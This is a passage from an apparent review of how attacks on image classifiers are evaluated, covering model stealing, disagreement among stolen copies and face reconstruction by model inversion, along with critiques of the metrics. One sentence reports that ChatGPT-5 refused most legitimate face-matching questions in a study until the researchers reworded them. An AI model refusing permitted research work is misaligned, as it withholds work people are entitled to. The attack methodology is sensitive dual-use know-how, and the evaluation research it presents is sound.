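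In-distribution images matter more for harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' copy scored only about one percentage point lower when they used 100,000 ImageNet photographs instead of 50,000 in-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, it scored about six points lower, at 72.3% compared with 78.4%.

### Generators that already know what photographs look like

DFME's generator starts from random weights, so its early images are noise. Recent attacks avoid this by using Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompt it for "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They train the copy on these images, then send some of them to the victim and train the copy further on the labels it returns.

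With 5,000 queries, Shi and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.5% accuracy, against the victim's 93.9%. DFME, with the same number of queries, reached 10.5%, about as good as guessing. But Shi and colleagues' copy was already 80.6% accurate before they sent any queries, so nearly all of its accuracy came from ordinary training on generated pictures, and the 5,000 queries added only about one point. Querying the victim helped more with 200,000 queries, which raised the copy's accuracy to 87.9%. Every attack that uses a pretrained generator should be reported with this zero-query accuracy, because it shows how much the attacker could have achieved without the victim.

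*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) instead searches Stable Diffusion's internal representation for images for which the victim's output is uncertain. With 2,000 queries, its copy of an SVHN classifier agreed with the victim 52.1% of the time, more than 16 percentage points better than attacks that train a generator from scratch. The search measures uncertainty by the entropy of the victim's output, but the experiments assume that the victim returns only a label, which always has zero entropy. The search as described therefore needs more information than the attacker is supposed to have.

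Thesia and Suthar stress that even the first query is a meaningful image. Such queries are realistic but not necessarily similar to house numbers, since a photograph of a beach is realistic too. An evaluator could measure the similarity by computing the FID between the queries and the victim's training images. Reporting the FID alongside accuracy would help show whether these attacks work because their images are close to the training data or simply because they aren't noise.

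*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) deals with a different gap, the change in the generator's images from one round of the attack to the next. Reducing this change should make the attack more stable, but the images can be consistent across rounds and still look nothing like the training data.

### What a fair comparison needs

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if they assume the same attacker knowledge. They divide this knowledge into three parts:

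- the attacker's data, which may come from the victim's training distribution, from the same problem domain, from an unrelated domain or from no real images at all;
- the victim's output, which may be labels, probabilities or explanations;
- the copy's design, which may or may not match the victim's.

This gives 24 combinations. Within one combination, researchers should use the same test data and report accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries. They should also report the number of queries an attack needs separately from the maximum it was allowed. DFME, for example, passed 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million of its 20 million queries.

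Pretrained models are another form of attacker knowledge, and papers often leave them out. Zhang and colleagues copied a classifier of 256 kinds of object using 10,000 images from the victim's own dataset. A copy that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.4%. A copy of the same design that started from random weights reached 20.1%. The queries matched the training distribution in both cases, so a comparison that ignored the starting weights could wrongly attribute the 58-point difference to the queries.

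Papers also differ in what they call "data-free". Zhu and colleagues use the term for their attack even though they send real ImageNet photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues apply it to any attack that trains the copy without real images, even if the image generator learned from millions of them.

Rerunning an earlier attack fairly is also difficult. When Zhu and colleagues ran DFME with 20 million queries, they got 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from the 88.1% first reported. They used different network designs from the original study, which may explain part of the gap. Truong and colleagues had the same trouble with MAZE, a rival attack, which never exceeded 45.6% in their tests. They warn that results can be sensitive to an attack's settings, and their own query totals exclude the queries used to tune those settings.

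Oliynyk and colleagues' review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers found that few were comparable. Only a small minority explicitly stated their assumptions about the attacker. A quarter of the 24 combinations had no papers, and the most popular had at most 11. No measure of success appeared in every paper. Only 7 papers reported whether the victim model started from pretrained weights, and only 18 reported this for the copy.

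The review also found that attacks without real images typically used at least 100 queries per training image. A survey that Oliynyk and colleagues cite found that most deployed models don't accept outside queries, and that some of the others allow fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. Only a small fraction of the reviewed papers tested attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries.

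## Stolen classifiers: agreement in outputs and what it leaves open

Accuracy and fidelity both depend only on the label a classifier chooses. If a victim assigns a 51% probability to pneumonia on an X-ray and a copy assigns 99%, the two count as agreeing, although a doctor might treat those answers very differently. Researchers have tried stricter comparisons that use the probabilities behind the labels or measure how much equally faithful copies differ from one another, but the scores from both approaches are easy to misread.

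### Equivalence for every query distribution

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) defines a goal for the attacker called *distributional equivalence*. When inputs are drawn from a query distribution, the inputs and the victim's predicted labels have a joint distribution, as do the same inputs and the copy's predicted labels. The copy is distributionally equivalent to the victim if the divergence between these two joint distributions is zero for every query distribution.

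Write q(x) for the probability of sending input x, and f(y|x) and g(y|x) for the probabilities that victim and copy give to label y. With KL divergence, the score is

$$E_{x\sim q}\left[\sum_y f(y|x)\log\frac{q(x)\,f(y|x)}{q(x)\,g(y|x)}\right]=E_{x\sim q}\big[KL(f(\cdot|x)\,\|\,g(\cdot|x))\big]$$

Both models receive the same inputs, so q(x) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the average divergence between the two models' predictions. This is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits a joint divergence into the divergence between the input distributions, here zero, and the average divergence between the label distributions given the inputs.

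Distributional equivalence compares the two models' answers, so despite its name it doesn't measure whether an attacker has recovered the training distribution. If someone queries a digit classifier with photographs of cats, the score can be zero because the two models give the same answers, even though cats don't resemble digits. The KL scores for robot controllers have the opposite limitation, since they don't take the victim's answers into account.

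The definition is very strict because it covers "every possible query distribution". One such distribution sends the same input every time, so the two models must give identical probabilities on each individual input. This is functional equivalence, extended from labels to probabilities. Karmakar and Basu's definition therefore rules out a possibility they raise, that distributional equivalence might be easier to achieve than functional equivalence. Any copy that achieves the first also achieves the second. An attacker can make the task easier only by settling for a small divergence on one particular query distribution.

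### A bound that can fall below zero

Marich's attacker receives only labels, so it can't compute the divergence between probabilities directly. Expanding the logarithm gives an exact identity:

$$E_{x\sim q}[KL(f\|g)]=E_{x\sim q}[\ell(f,g)]-E_{x\sim q}[H(f)]$$

Here ℓ(f, g) = −Σ f log g is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and H(f) = −Σ f log f is the entropy of the victim's prediction, a measure of how unsure the victim is. Karmakar and Basu's Theorem 3.2 puts the copy's entropy in place of the victim's:

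$$KL\le\min_g\big\{E_{x\sim q}[\ell(f,g)]-H(g)\big\}$$

This inequality is false in general. Suppose that, on a single query, the victim is certain the image shows a cat, while the copy assigns 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog". The true KL divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. The cross-entropy and the copy's entropy are also both 0.69, so their difference, the supposed upper bound, is zero. If the copy instead assigns 78% to "cat", the supposed bound falls to −0.28, even though KL divergence is never negative.

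Karmakar and Basu wrongly assume in their proof that a copy trained on the victim's answers is never less certain than the victim. They justify this with the rule that a variable computed from another can't have more entropy than the original. But the copy doesn't compute its answer to a new input from the victim's answer to that input. A copy that has seen only a few hundred answers will often be much less certain than a well-trained victim.

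The mistake matters little in practice. The victim's entropy doesn't depend on the copy, so for a fixed set of queries, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. If the victim returns only a label, one can treat it as assigning that label a probability of 100%. Its entropy is then zero, and the divergence equals the ordinary training loss. The copy's entropy is still useful for choosing queries, because inputs with high entropy are often informative, but this familiar rule of thumb doesn't depend on the theorem.

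### Letting the attacker pick the test

Karmakar and Basu then propose to minimise the divergence over the query distribution as well as over the copy:

$$\min_g\ \min_q\ E_{x\sim q}\big[KL(f(\cdot|x)\|g(\cdot|x))\big]$$

The goal is an attack that needs few queries, but taken literally, this formula favors easy queries, because an average is lowest when all the weight falls on the smallest value. If the query distribution contains only one picture of a 7, a copy that matches the victim on that picture could get a perfect score even if it is wrong about everything else.

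Their definition calls for the reverse, a copy that does well even on the least favourable query distribution:

$$\min_g\ \max_q\ E_{x\sim q}\big[KL(f(\cdot|x)\|g(\cdot|x))\big]$$

DFME, the attack that generates its own query images, has this min-max form. Marich's algorithm is also closer to it than to the published formula. In each round, the attacker starts with a public collection of images or texts and narrows it down in three steps:

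1. It keeps the inputs about which the current copy is most unsure.
2. From these it selects a varied subset, so that the queries don't all test the same weakness.
3. It keeps the inputs closest to earlier queries that the copy got most wrong, and sends them to the victim.

So the attacker is right to look for hard queries. But the formula would be a poor basis for an evaluation, because an attacker could choose the inputs it is judged on.

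### What Marich achieved

Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with five other ways of choosing queries from the same public collection, including random choice. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on the victim's task, and its last column shows the result for the best of the five alternatives.

| Victim and its accuracy | Queries | Copy | Marich | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression, 90.82% | 1,863 handwritten letters | Same design | 73.98% | 52.60% |
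| Digits, logistic regression, 90.82% | 959 CIFAR-10 photographs | Same design | 81.06% | 79.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 91.82% | 8,429 ImageNet photographs | Small network | 56.11% | 42.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 91.82% | 8,429 ImageNet photographs | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 71.65% | 70.67% |
| News topics, BERT, 98.65% | 474 other news articles | Same design | 85.45% | 79.25% |

Marich came first in every row, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the network used for the copy. It beat the best alternative by 14 points on CIFAR-10 with a small network, but by only one point with a pretrained ResNet-18. Choosing the photographs at random gave 70.49% with the ResNet-18, so its pretrained weights evidently mattered more than the choice of queries.

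With the digit victim, half as many CIFAR-10 photographs produced a better copy than letters did, although letters look more like digits.

Karmakar and Basu report that the KL divergence between the victim's and the copy's predictions was 2 to 4 times lower with Marich than with the alternatives in the two main cases, and 2 to 10 times lower across all their experiments. These ratios don't show how closely any copy matched the victim, since a copy can have a quarter of the divergence of a very poor one and still be poor. A copy with 56% accuracy is clearly not equivalent to a victim with 92%.

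Label agreement improved less consistently, with gains ranging from almost none to about 30%. The two scores can rank copies differently because they penalise different errors. Suppose the victim gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. A copy that gives "cat" 90% chooses the same label but has a divergence of 0.31, while one that gives "cat" 49% chooses the other label but has a divergence of only 0.02. The first copy is better for an attacker who only needs the same decisions, and the second is better for one who wants to know how confident the victim is.

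Karmakar and Basu also tested whether the copies reveal anything about the victim's training data. In a *membership inference* attack, an attacker guesses whether a given example was in the victim's training set. This attack was 84% to 96% accurate on Marich's copies in most cases, which Karmakar and Basu take as a sign that the copies retain information about the private data.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the examples from outside the training set came from different collections, such as letters for a digit classifier. An attacker could do well by telling letters from digits, without recognising a single training image. The test also included far more members than non-members. With the ResNet-18 copy, the attack correctly identified 99.27% of the members but only 10.54% of the non-members, and still scored 90.40% overall. Those figures imply that nine in ten test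 examples were members, so answering "member" every time would have scored 90%.

### Equally faithful copies that disagree

All these scores measure how close one copy is to the victim. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, ask how much the result depends on which copy the attacker happens to get. The attacker sees the victim's answers only on the inputs sent, so many copies that behave differently on other inputs can fit those answers about equally well.

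Statisticians call such a group of nearly equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Formally, it contains every model whose average error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's error. Baltz and colleagues take the stolen copy as the reference and use two main measures of disagreement. Let g be the reference copy, R the set of alternatives and N the number of test inputs:

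$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in R}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne g(x_i)]\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{h\in R}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne g(x_i)]$$

*Discrepancy* is the largest share of inputs on which any single copy disagrees with the reference. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one copy disagrees with the reference. An invented example with five inputs and three copies shows the difference, with Copy A as the reference.

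| Input | Victim | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 3 | dog | dog | dog | cat |
| 4 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | dog |

Each copy matches the victim on four of the five inputs, so all three have a fidelity of 80%. Copy B differs from Copy A on inputs 1 and 2, and Copy C differs from Copy A on inputs 1 and 3, so the discrepancy is 40%. At least one copy differs from Copy A on inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the ambiguity is 60%.

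Both measures use only the copies' columns, so an ambiguity of 60% doesn't mean that any copy differs from the victim on 60% of inputs. Fidelity limits discrepancy, since two copies that each match the victim on 80% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 40%. It doesn't limit ambiguity in this way. Adding a fourth copy whose only mistake was on input 4 would raise the ambiguity to 80% but leave the discrepancy at 40%.

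### High ambiguity, low discrepancy

Baltz and colleagues trained one victim classifier per dataset and stole it once with each of two attacks. *Knockoff Nets* adapts its queries during the attack, while *prediction-API stealing* trains the copy on the probabilities the victim returns. The queries came from the same datasets as the training examples, and the copy had the same design as the victim, so conditions favoured the attacker.

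The researchers then made variants of each copy with *dropout*, which randomly switches off a small share of a network's connections or units. At each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%, they made 5,000 variants for the tabular data and medical images and 500 for the text. The table covers three prediction tasks based on US census data and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. Its ranges combine results from both attacks.

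| Dataset | Dropout rates | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1–10% | about 0.96 | 0.30–0.74 | below 0.044 |
| Employment | 1–3% | about 0.95 | 0.28–0.65 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Moving home | 1–3% | above 0.94 | 0.40–1.00 | close to 0 |
| Income | 1–3% | mostly above 0.85 | 0.20–0.74 | 0.08–0.10 |

PneumoniaMNIST is the clearest case. Fidelity stayed near 0.96 at every dropout rate, but ambiguity rose from about 0.30 to 0.72 with Knockoff Nets and from 0.33 to 0.74 with prediction-API stealing. Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity doesn't make a stolen model interchangeable with its victim.

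That conclusion is right, but the discrepancy for these X-rays is much less alarming than the ambiguity. No variant disagreed with the reference copy on more than 4.35% of images, so averaged over all images, at most 4.35% of the variants disagreed with it. At most 11% of images can therefore have had 40% or more of the variants disagreeing with the reference. On most of the "ambiguous" X-rays, only a small minority of variants must have given a different answer.

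The results were more extreme for predicting who moved home. Ambiguity reached 1.00, so every person's prediction changed under at least one variant, while discrepancy stayed close to zero. With 5,000 variants, this is possible even if each variant changes the prediction for only one person in 5,000.

### Ambiguity and the number of copies

Adding a variant can turn an unambiguous input into an ambiguous one but never the reverse. Suppose each variant has a one in 1,000 chance of changing the label of a particular X-ray. With 100 variants, there is about a 10% chance that the image counts as ambiguous. With 5,000, the chance is over 99%. An ambiguity score therefore means little unless the number of variants is also reported, and the text results, which used 500 variants per rate, aren't directly comparable with the others.

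*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that are less sensitive to a single dissenting model. For an input with two possible labels, the *conflict ratio* is the share of models that choose the less popular label, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The *δ-ambiguity* is the share of inputs whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen threshold δ. With a threshold of 0.4, an input counts only if the models are almost evenly split, so an input on which one copy in 5,000 disagrees is not counted. Ordinary ambiguity is the special case with a threshold of zero.

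They also found that ambiguity can level off quickly as more models are added. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of about 0.48. An algorithm that lists every sufficiently good tree of a certain kind found over 2 million of them, with an ambiguity of about 0.52. So ambiguity doesn't necessarily reach 1 when the set of models is large. But neural networks may behave differently from small decision trees, and a plot of ambiguity against the number of variants would show whether Baltz and colleagues' scores had leveled off.

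### How far apart the probabilities are

Both ambiguity and discrepancy count changed labels, and as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out, such measures throw away information about confidence. Baltz and colleagues therefore also report *Rashomon capacity*, which measures how widely the models' probabilities spread on a single input:

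$$C(x)=\sup_w\ \inf_r\ \sum_{h\in R}w_h\,KL(h(\cdot|x)\,\|\,r)$$

Here r is a compromise prediction, chosen to be as close as possible to the models' predictions, and the weights w are largest for the models whose predictions are hardest to reconcile. For two equally weighted models, the sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions.

Suppose one copy gives pneumonia a probability of 60% and another gives it 40%. The predicted label changes, but the capacity is only 0.03 bits out of a maximum of 1. If the copies give 90% and 10%, the capacity is 0.53 bits. If they give 51% and 99%, both predict pneumonia, so fidelity, ambiguity and discrepancy all miss the difference, but the capacity is at least 0.27 bits.

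On a set of financial texts, the two attacks led to the same ambiguity at 3% dropout, 0.322, but the capacity was 0.20 with Knockoff Nets and 0.14 with prediction-API stealing. The Knockoff Nets variants therefore differed more in their confidence, even though the same share of texts had a disputed label. (Baltz and colleagues formally define their measure as 2 to the power C, which can't be less than 1, so their published values must be C itself.)

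Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, showed that an input's capacity can be accounted for by at most as many models as there are classes, however many models are in the set. For a pneumonia classifier with two classes, two copies are enough. This makes the measure easier to interpret, but it is still a worst case, because a single extreme copy can raise the capacity of an input on which thousands of others agree.

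### Variants of one theft

A thief ends up with a trained copy, whereas Baltz and colleagues mostly compare versions of a single trained model that they have randomly altered with dropout. They acknowledge that dropout explores only models close to the original, and argue that their results are therefore conservative. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, give some support for this in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found more varied models by training again from scratch than by applying dropout to a finished model.

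But dropout can also exaggerate disagreement if it produces models that are too poor to belong in the set. Hsu, Li and colleagues guard against this by discarding any model whose loss is too high. On credit-approval data, skipping this check roughly doubled the estimated variance of the models' scores at one setting and increased it more than a hundredfold at another. Baltz and colleagues describe such a filter only for their text experiment.

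Baltz and colleagues also used much more dropout on large image networks, with rates of 1% to 10% on a ResNet-50, where Hsu, Li and colleagues went no higher than 0.2%. Fidelity stayed steady on PneumoniaMNIST, which suggests that those variants were still good copies. On BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images, fidelity was only about 0.81, so an ambiguity above 0.80 is much weaker evidence of what high fidelity leaves open.

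The experiments also don't test whether applying dropout to the victim itself gives the same ambiguity. If it does, the disagreement is a general property of such networks on these images rather than a result of the theft. It is therefore hard to say how much of the ambiguity comes from the attacker's limited queries.

A more direct experiment would steal the same victim several hundred times, with new random starting weights and a new sample of queries each time. Frohnapfel and colleagues' results suggest that changing the sample matters. They built an artificial dataset in which no classifier could do better than guessing on half of the points. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same examples missed much of this ambiguity, while 200 trees trained on resampled examples revealed most of it. The experiment would take far more resources than dropout, but it would show how much real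 attackers' copies differ.

### Who gets the different answers

Even a small discrepancy can matter if it falls mainly on one group. Suppose a copy disagrees with the victim on 40 of 1,000 applicants, which gives a fidelity of 96%. If 100 of the applicants belong to a minority, 4 of them get a different decision when the disagreements are spread evenly and 40 do when the disagreements all fall on the minority, though the overall fidelity is 96% either way.

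Baltz and colleagues looked for such effects in the census tasks by comparing predictions for white and Black people. One measure, *statistical parity*, is the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a positive prediction. Another, *equal opportunity*, is the gap between the shares of each group's truly positive cases that the model recognises. The variants differed noticeably on these measures for income and employment, and less for moving home. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would show directly whether a copy matches the victim less closely for one group than for the other.

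## Reconstructed faces: when the evaluator is fooled

A face recogniser is a classifier whose labels are people. In a *model inversion* attack, the attacker picks one of these people and searches for images that the recogniser confidently labels as that person, hoping the images will show the person's face. The attacker wants the private training data and may have no use for a copy of the model. The result is usually a typical portrait of the person rather than a particular photograph from the training set.

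A person can compare two faces, but one experiment can produce thousands of reconstructions, so researchers have mostly used other neural networks to make the comparison. These networks can make the same mistakes as the victim model.

### Searching for a face

Most recent attacks use an image generator G trained on public photographs of other people. The attacker adjusts the generator's input numbers, w, until the victim f recognises the target person y:

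$$w^*=\arg\min_w\big[-\log f(y\,|\,G(w))+\lambda L_{prior}(w)\big]$$

The first term is small when the victim gives the target person a high probability. The second penalises images that don't look like plausible faces, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Attackers who know the victim's parameters can calculate how each change to w would affect the victim's output. Other attackers have to work from the probabilities or labels it returns.

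The formula rewards any image that the victim model accepts, whether or not it resembles the person. The victim model's output is therefore useless for evaluating the attack, because the attack has already optimised it.

### Accuracy, distance and FID

The standard remedy is a second classifier h, which researchers train on the same private photographs, usually with a different network design. For M reconstructions x̂ⱼ with target people cⱼ,

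$$\text{attack accuracy}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathbb 1[h(\hat x_j)=c_j]$$

A top-5 version counts an attack as successful if the target is among the five people the second classifier ranks as most likely. Attack accuracy tests whether a reconstruction contains something that another network can use to identify the person. It doesn't test whether a human would recognise them. It also doesn't reward variety, so an attack can score 100% by repeating a single portrait of each person.

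*Nearest-neighbour feature distance* compares a reconstruction with the target's real photographs. A network φ turns each image into a list of features, and the score is the average distance to the closest photograph:

$$\delta=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\ \min_{i:\,y_i=c_j}\|\phi(\hat x_j)-\phi(x_i)\|_2$$

This distance gives partial credit for near misses, but it also ignores variety and depends on the network that supplies the features. If that network is the second classifier, the distance may miss the same errors that the classifier misses.

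FID compares the set of reconstructions with the set of private photographs. The score reflects realism and variety, but it doesn't depend on which person each reconstruction is meant to show, just as it doesn't depend on which prompt produced an image.

### Twelve attacks, five rankings

*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a common test bench for these attacks. Its nine metrics are two kinds of attack accuracy, two feature distances, FID and four measures of quality and variety. The first feature distance uses the second classifier's features, and the other uses those of a face network trained on a separate collection. The researchers also showed 160 people five private photographs of each of 60 targets and asked them to pick the three reconstructions that looked most similar. The table gives results for seven of the twelve attack variants, on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

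| Attack | Attack accuracy | Distance, second classifier | Distance, separate network | FID | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | 92.6% | 136 | 0.73 | 118 | 33% |
| PPA | 91.3% | 168 | 0.77 | 46 | 56% |
| IF-GMI | 81.5% | 263 | 0.71 | 48 | 42% |
| LOMMA + GMI | 73.5% | 137 | 0.95 | 111 | 7% |
| Mirror (white-box) | 34.8% | 198 | 1.05 | 60 | 49% |
| LOKT | 32.8% | 127 | 1.12 | 128 | 6% |
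| GMI | 7.3% | 135 | 1.33 | 120 | 4% |

PLG-MI has the highest accuracy, but people preferred the faces from PPA and even those from Mirror, whose accuracy is just over a third of PLG-MI's. Distance in the second classifier's features looks like an even worse measure, because it ranks GMI third of the twelve attacks although the same classifier assigns only 7% of GMI's images to the right person.

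Across all twelve attacks, the Spearman rank correlation with people's choices is 0.58 for the distance from the separate face network, 0.54 for attack accuracy and 0.40 for FID. The correlation is −0.39 for the second classifier's distance, so the attacks that scored better on it tended to look worse to people. Twelve attacks are too few to rank the metrics with confidence. People were also choosing the best of the images offered, so they may have picked a realistic face over a closer but uglier likeness.

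The gap between accuracy and FID comes partly from the search. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, saw the faces deteriorate as PLG-MI ran, because the search had pushed w away from the values on which the generator was trained. Continuing the search can therefore raise accuracy while making the faces less realistic.

### Scoring only the successes

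Computing FID or feature distance only on the reconstructions the second classifier accepts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attacks A and B each produce 1,000 images. The classifier accepts 100 of A's, with an average feature distance of 0.6, and 900 of B's, with an average of 0.8. Every rejected image has a distance of 1.4. A looks better if only accepted images are counted, but B has the lower average over all images, at 0.86 compared with 1.32 for A.

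A small set of successes also biases FID in the opposite direction by inflating the score. Neither metric then gives an independent check on attack accuracy, because any wrong face that fooled the classifier stays in the set. Reporting both versions, with the number of images used for each, would avoid the problem.

### A language model as judge

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined how often the second classifier accepts a face that doesn't look like the target. As the reference judge, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also accepts images. They gave it one reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked for a yes or no on whether they showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Judging nearly 72,000 images cost about $21.

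The researchers first tested the judge on real FaceScrub photographs, where it returned "yes" for 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching pairs. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer about 80% of the matching questions, but did about as well as Gemini once the researchers removed the wording about identity. Changing the reference photographs barely affected the results, but rephrasing the question moved the measured success rate by about three percentage points.

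Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions with a yes-or-no vote, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The other 85, or 28%, were ties. Votes cast by coin toss would tie 37.5% of the time. Many of these faces may therefore have no clear right answer against which to check a metric.

Of the remaining images, the judge accepted 95.2% of those people accepted and 22.9% of those people rejected. Elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 15.1% without explaining the difference. By either figure, the judge is more lenient than people.

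### What the judge rejected

Ho and colleagues applied the judge to 23 attacks on undefended models and four on defended models. The *false-positive rate* is the share of reconstructions rejected by the judge that the second classifier accepted. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of reconstructions accepted by the second classifier that the judge rejected.

| Attack and source of public images | Accepted by classifier | Accepted by judge | False-positive rate | Successes rejected by judge |
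|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, photographs (FFHQ) | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, photographs (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 65% |
| IF-GMI, painted and sculpted faces (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 98% |
| PLG-MI, photographs (CelebA) | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 26% |
| KED-MI, photographs (FFHQ) | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 60% |
| PPA, dog breeds (AFHQ) | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 19% |

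PLG-MI's false-positive rate of 99.5% means that the classifier accepted nearly every bad reconstruction. But most of PLG-MI's reconstructions were good, so only about a quarter of the ones the classifier accepted were bad. Almost none of the accepted reconstructions from IF-GMI with artworks looked like the target, although its false-positive rate was lower.

The second classifier's verdict is also very weak evidence about any single face. In the first row, it accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that the judge accepted and 90.1% of those the judge rejected. For PLG-MI, it accepted the judge's rejects slightly more often than the reconstructions the judge accepted. It separated the two groups better for dogs, where it accepted 89.1% of the reconstructions the judge accepted and 61.1% of those the judge rejected.

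The size of the problem depends on who supplies the reference. Measured against people's verdicts, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7%, which is still poor but lower than the judge-based rate for all but one of the undefended attacks. Dropping the tied images may have removed the faces most likely to fool the classifier.

The judge's false acceptances suggest that some attacks are even weaker than the table shows. If it wrongly accepts 15% to 23% of bad faces, PPA's true success rate in the first row would be around 8% to 17% instead of 28%. This correction is rough because the error rate clearly varies between attacks, as the judge accepted only 1.6% of the faces made with artworks.

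Because of these errors, attack accuracy can favour the defence that protects people less. In one defence, the owner keeps the early layers of a pretrained network fixed and trains only the later layers on private photographs. Against PPA, this cut attack accuracy from 84.7% to 34.2%, but the success rate according to the judge fell only from 28.7% to 25.1%. Another defence, which removes some of the network's shortcut connections, left attack accuracy higher, at 42.5%, but lowered the judge's rate further, to 18.4%.

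### Why one wrong face fools two classifiers

A classifier that has to separate 530 people can use any detail that helps. Suppose one person's photographs share an unusual texture around the hairline. Two networks trained on those photographs may both learn to rely on it. If the attacker's search finds a stranger's face with that texture, both networks will classify it as the person in the photographs.

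Ho and colleagues link such faces to *Type I adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed so much that they look very different to a person, though the classifier's answer stays the same. In their notation, the victim and the second classifier both assign the reconstruction to y, but an ideal observer does not. This formal match nearly restates the definition of a false positive, and their transfer experiment is more informative.

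Of the PPA reconstructions that the judge had rejected, a second classifier accepted 89.0% with one network design and 74.0% with another. As a control, the same classifiers were given photographs of unrelated people with random target labels, and they accepted 0.9% and 0.2%.

The contrast shows that the rejected faces carry information that both networks use. It doesn't show that people can't see this information, because a reconstruction may partly resemble the target and still fail the judge's test. Real lookalikes would make a better control than random strangers, who don't resemble the target at all. Ideally, the control would use photographs that people find about as similar to the target as the rejected reconstructions.

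*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined the signal the attacker follows, which is the victim model's gradient. At each step, the gradient indicates which pixel changes would raise the model's confidence. Most of this signal pointed away from any image the generator could produce, and it aligned with realistic changes only slightly better than a random direction did. The generator filters out the changes it cannot produce, which helps explain why the results look like faces.

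Peng and colleagues improved the signal by averaging it over slightly cropped, flipped and rotated versions of the image. Against one face recogniser, this raised PPA's attack accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8% and reduced the feature distance from 0.80 to 0.69. The faces may have become better likenesses. But an image that keeps its score after cropping and rotation is also more likely to keep it with a different classifier, whatever it looks like to people, so attack accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

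### In defence of the second classifier

Qiu and colleagues justify attack accuracy as a measure by arguing that reconstructions expose more private information if they also succeed on another classifier trained on the same data. They point out that the attacks aim to recover what distinguishes a person and don't have to reproduce an original photograph.

A second classifier almost never accepts a random stranger as the target, so a reconstructed face it accepts must contain information about the target's training photographs. If the attacker wants to get past another face recognition system, it doesn't matter whether a human would see the likeness. The "false" positives may then be real successes, though the right test would use a recogniser trained on different photographs of the same people.

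The second classifier also works well when an attack recovers a planted decoy instead of a face. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) defends a model by assigning each person a faint pattern, blending it into photographs of random people during training, and teaching the victim model to label those photographs as that person. The attacker's search tends to find the pattern because it is easier to reproduce than a face. A second classifier trained without the patterns hasn't learned to link them to names, so attack accuracy correctly falls. The second classifier fails when the misleading features come from the photographs themselves, because both networks can then learn them.

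The language model only decides whether two faces match, while the second classifier has to pick one person out of hundreds. The language model might therefore accept a bland face as a match for several different people. A stricter test would be to show it photographs of several candidates and ask which one the reconstruction depicts.

Attack accuracy is still not a sound measure of whether people could recognise someone from a reconstruction, which is how readers usually understand a claim that an attack "recovers faces". Papers that make this claim should report a sample of human judgments alongside any automatic score.

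### Counting the photographs recovered

Even a perfect measure of likeness would not show how much of the training set an attack exposes. One good likeness of a face may be enough to identify a person. In a medical classifier, however, the typical image of a disease is public knowledge, and the harm comes from recovering a particular patient's scan.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, therefore score each private image separately. Their Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS) matches every reconstruction to the closest private image, using a distance designed to reflect how similar images look to people. A private image may attract several reconstructions or none. With N private images,

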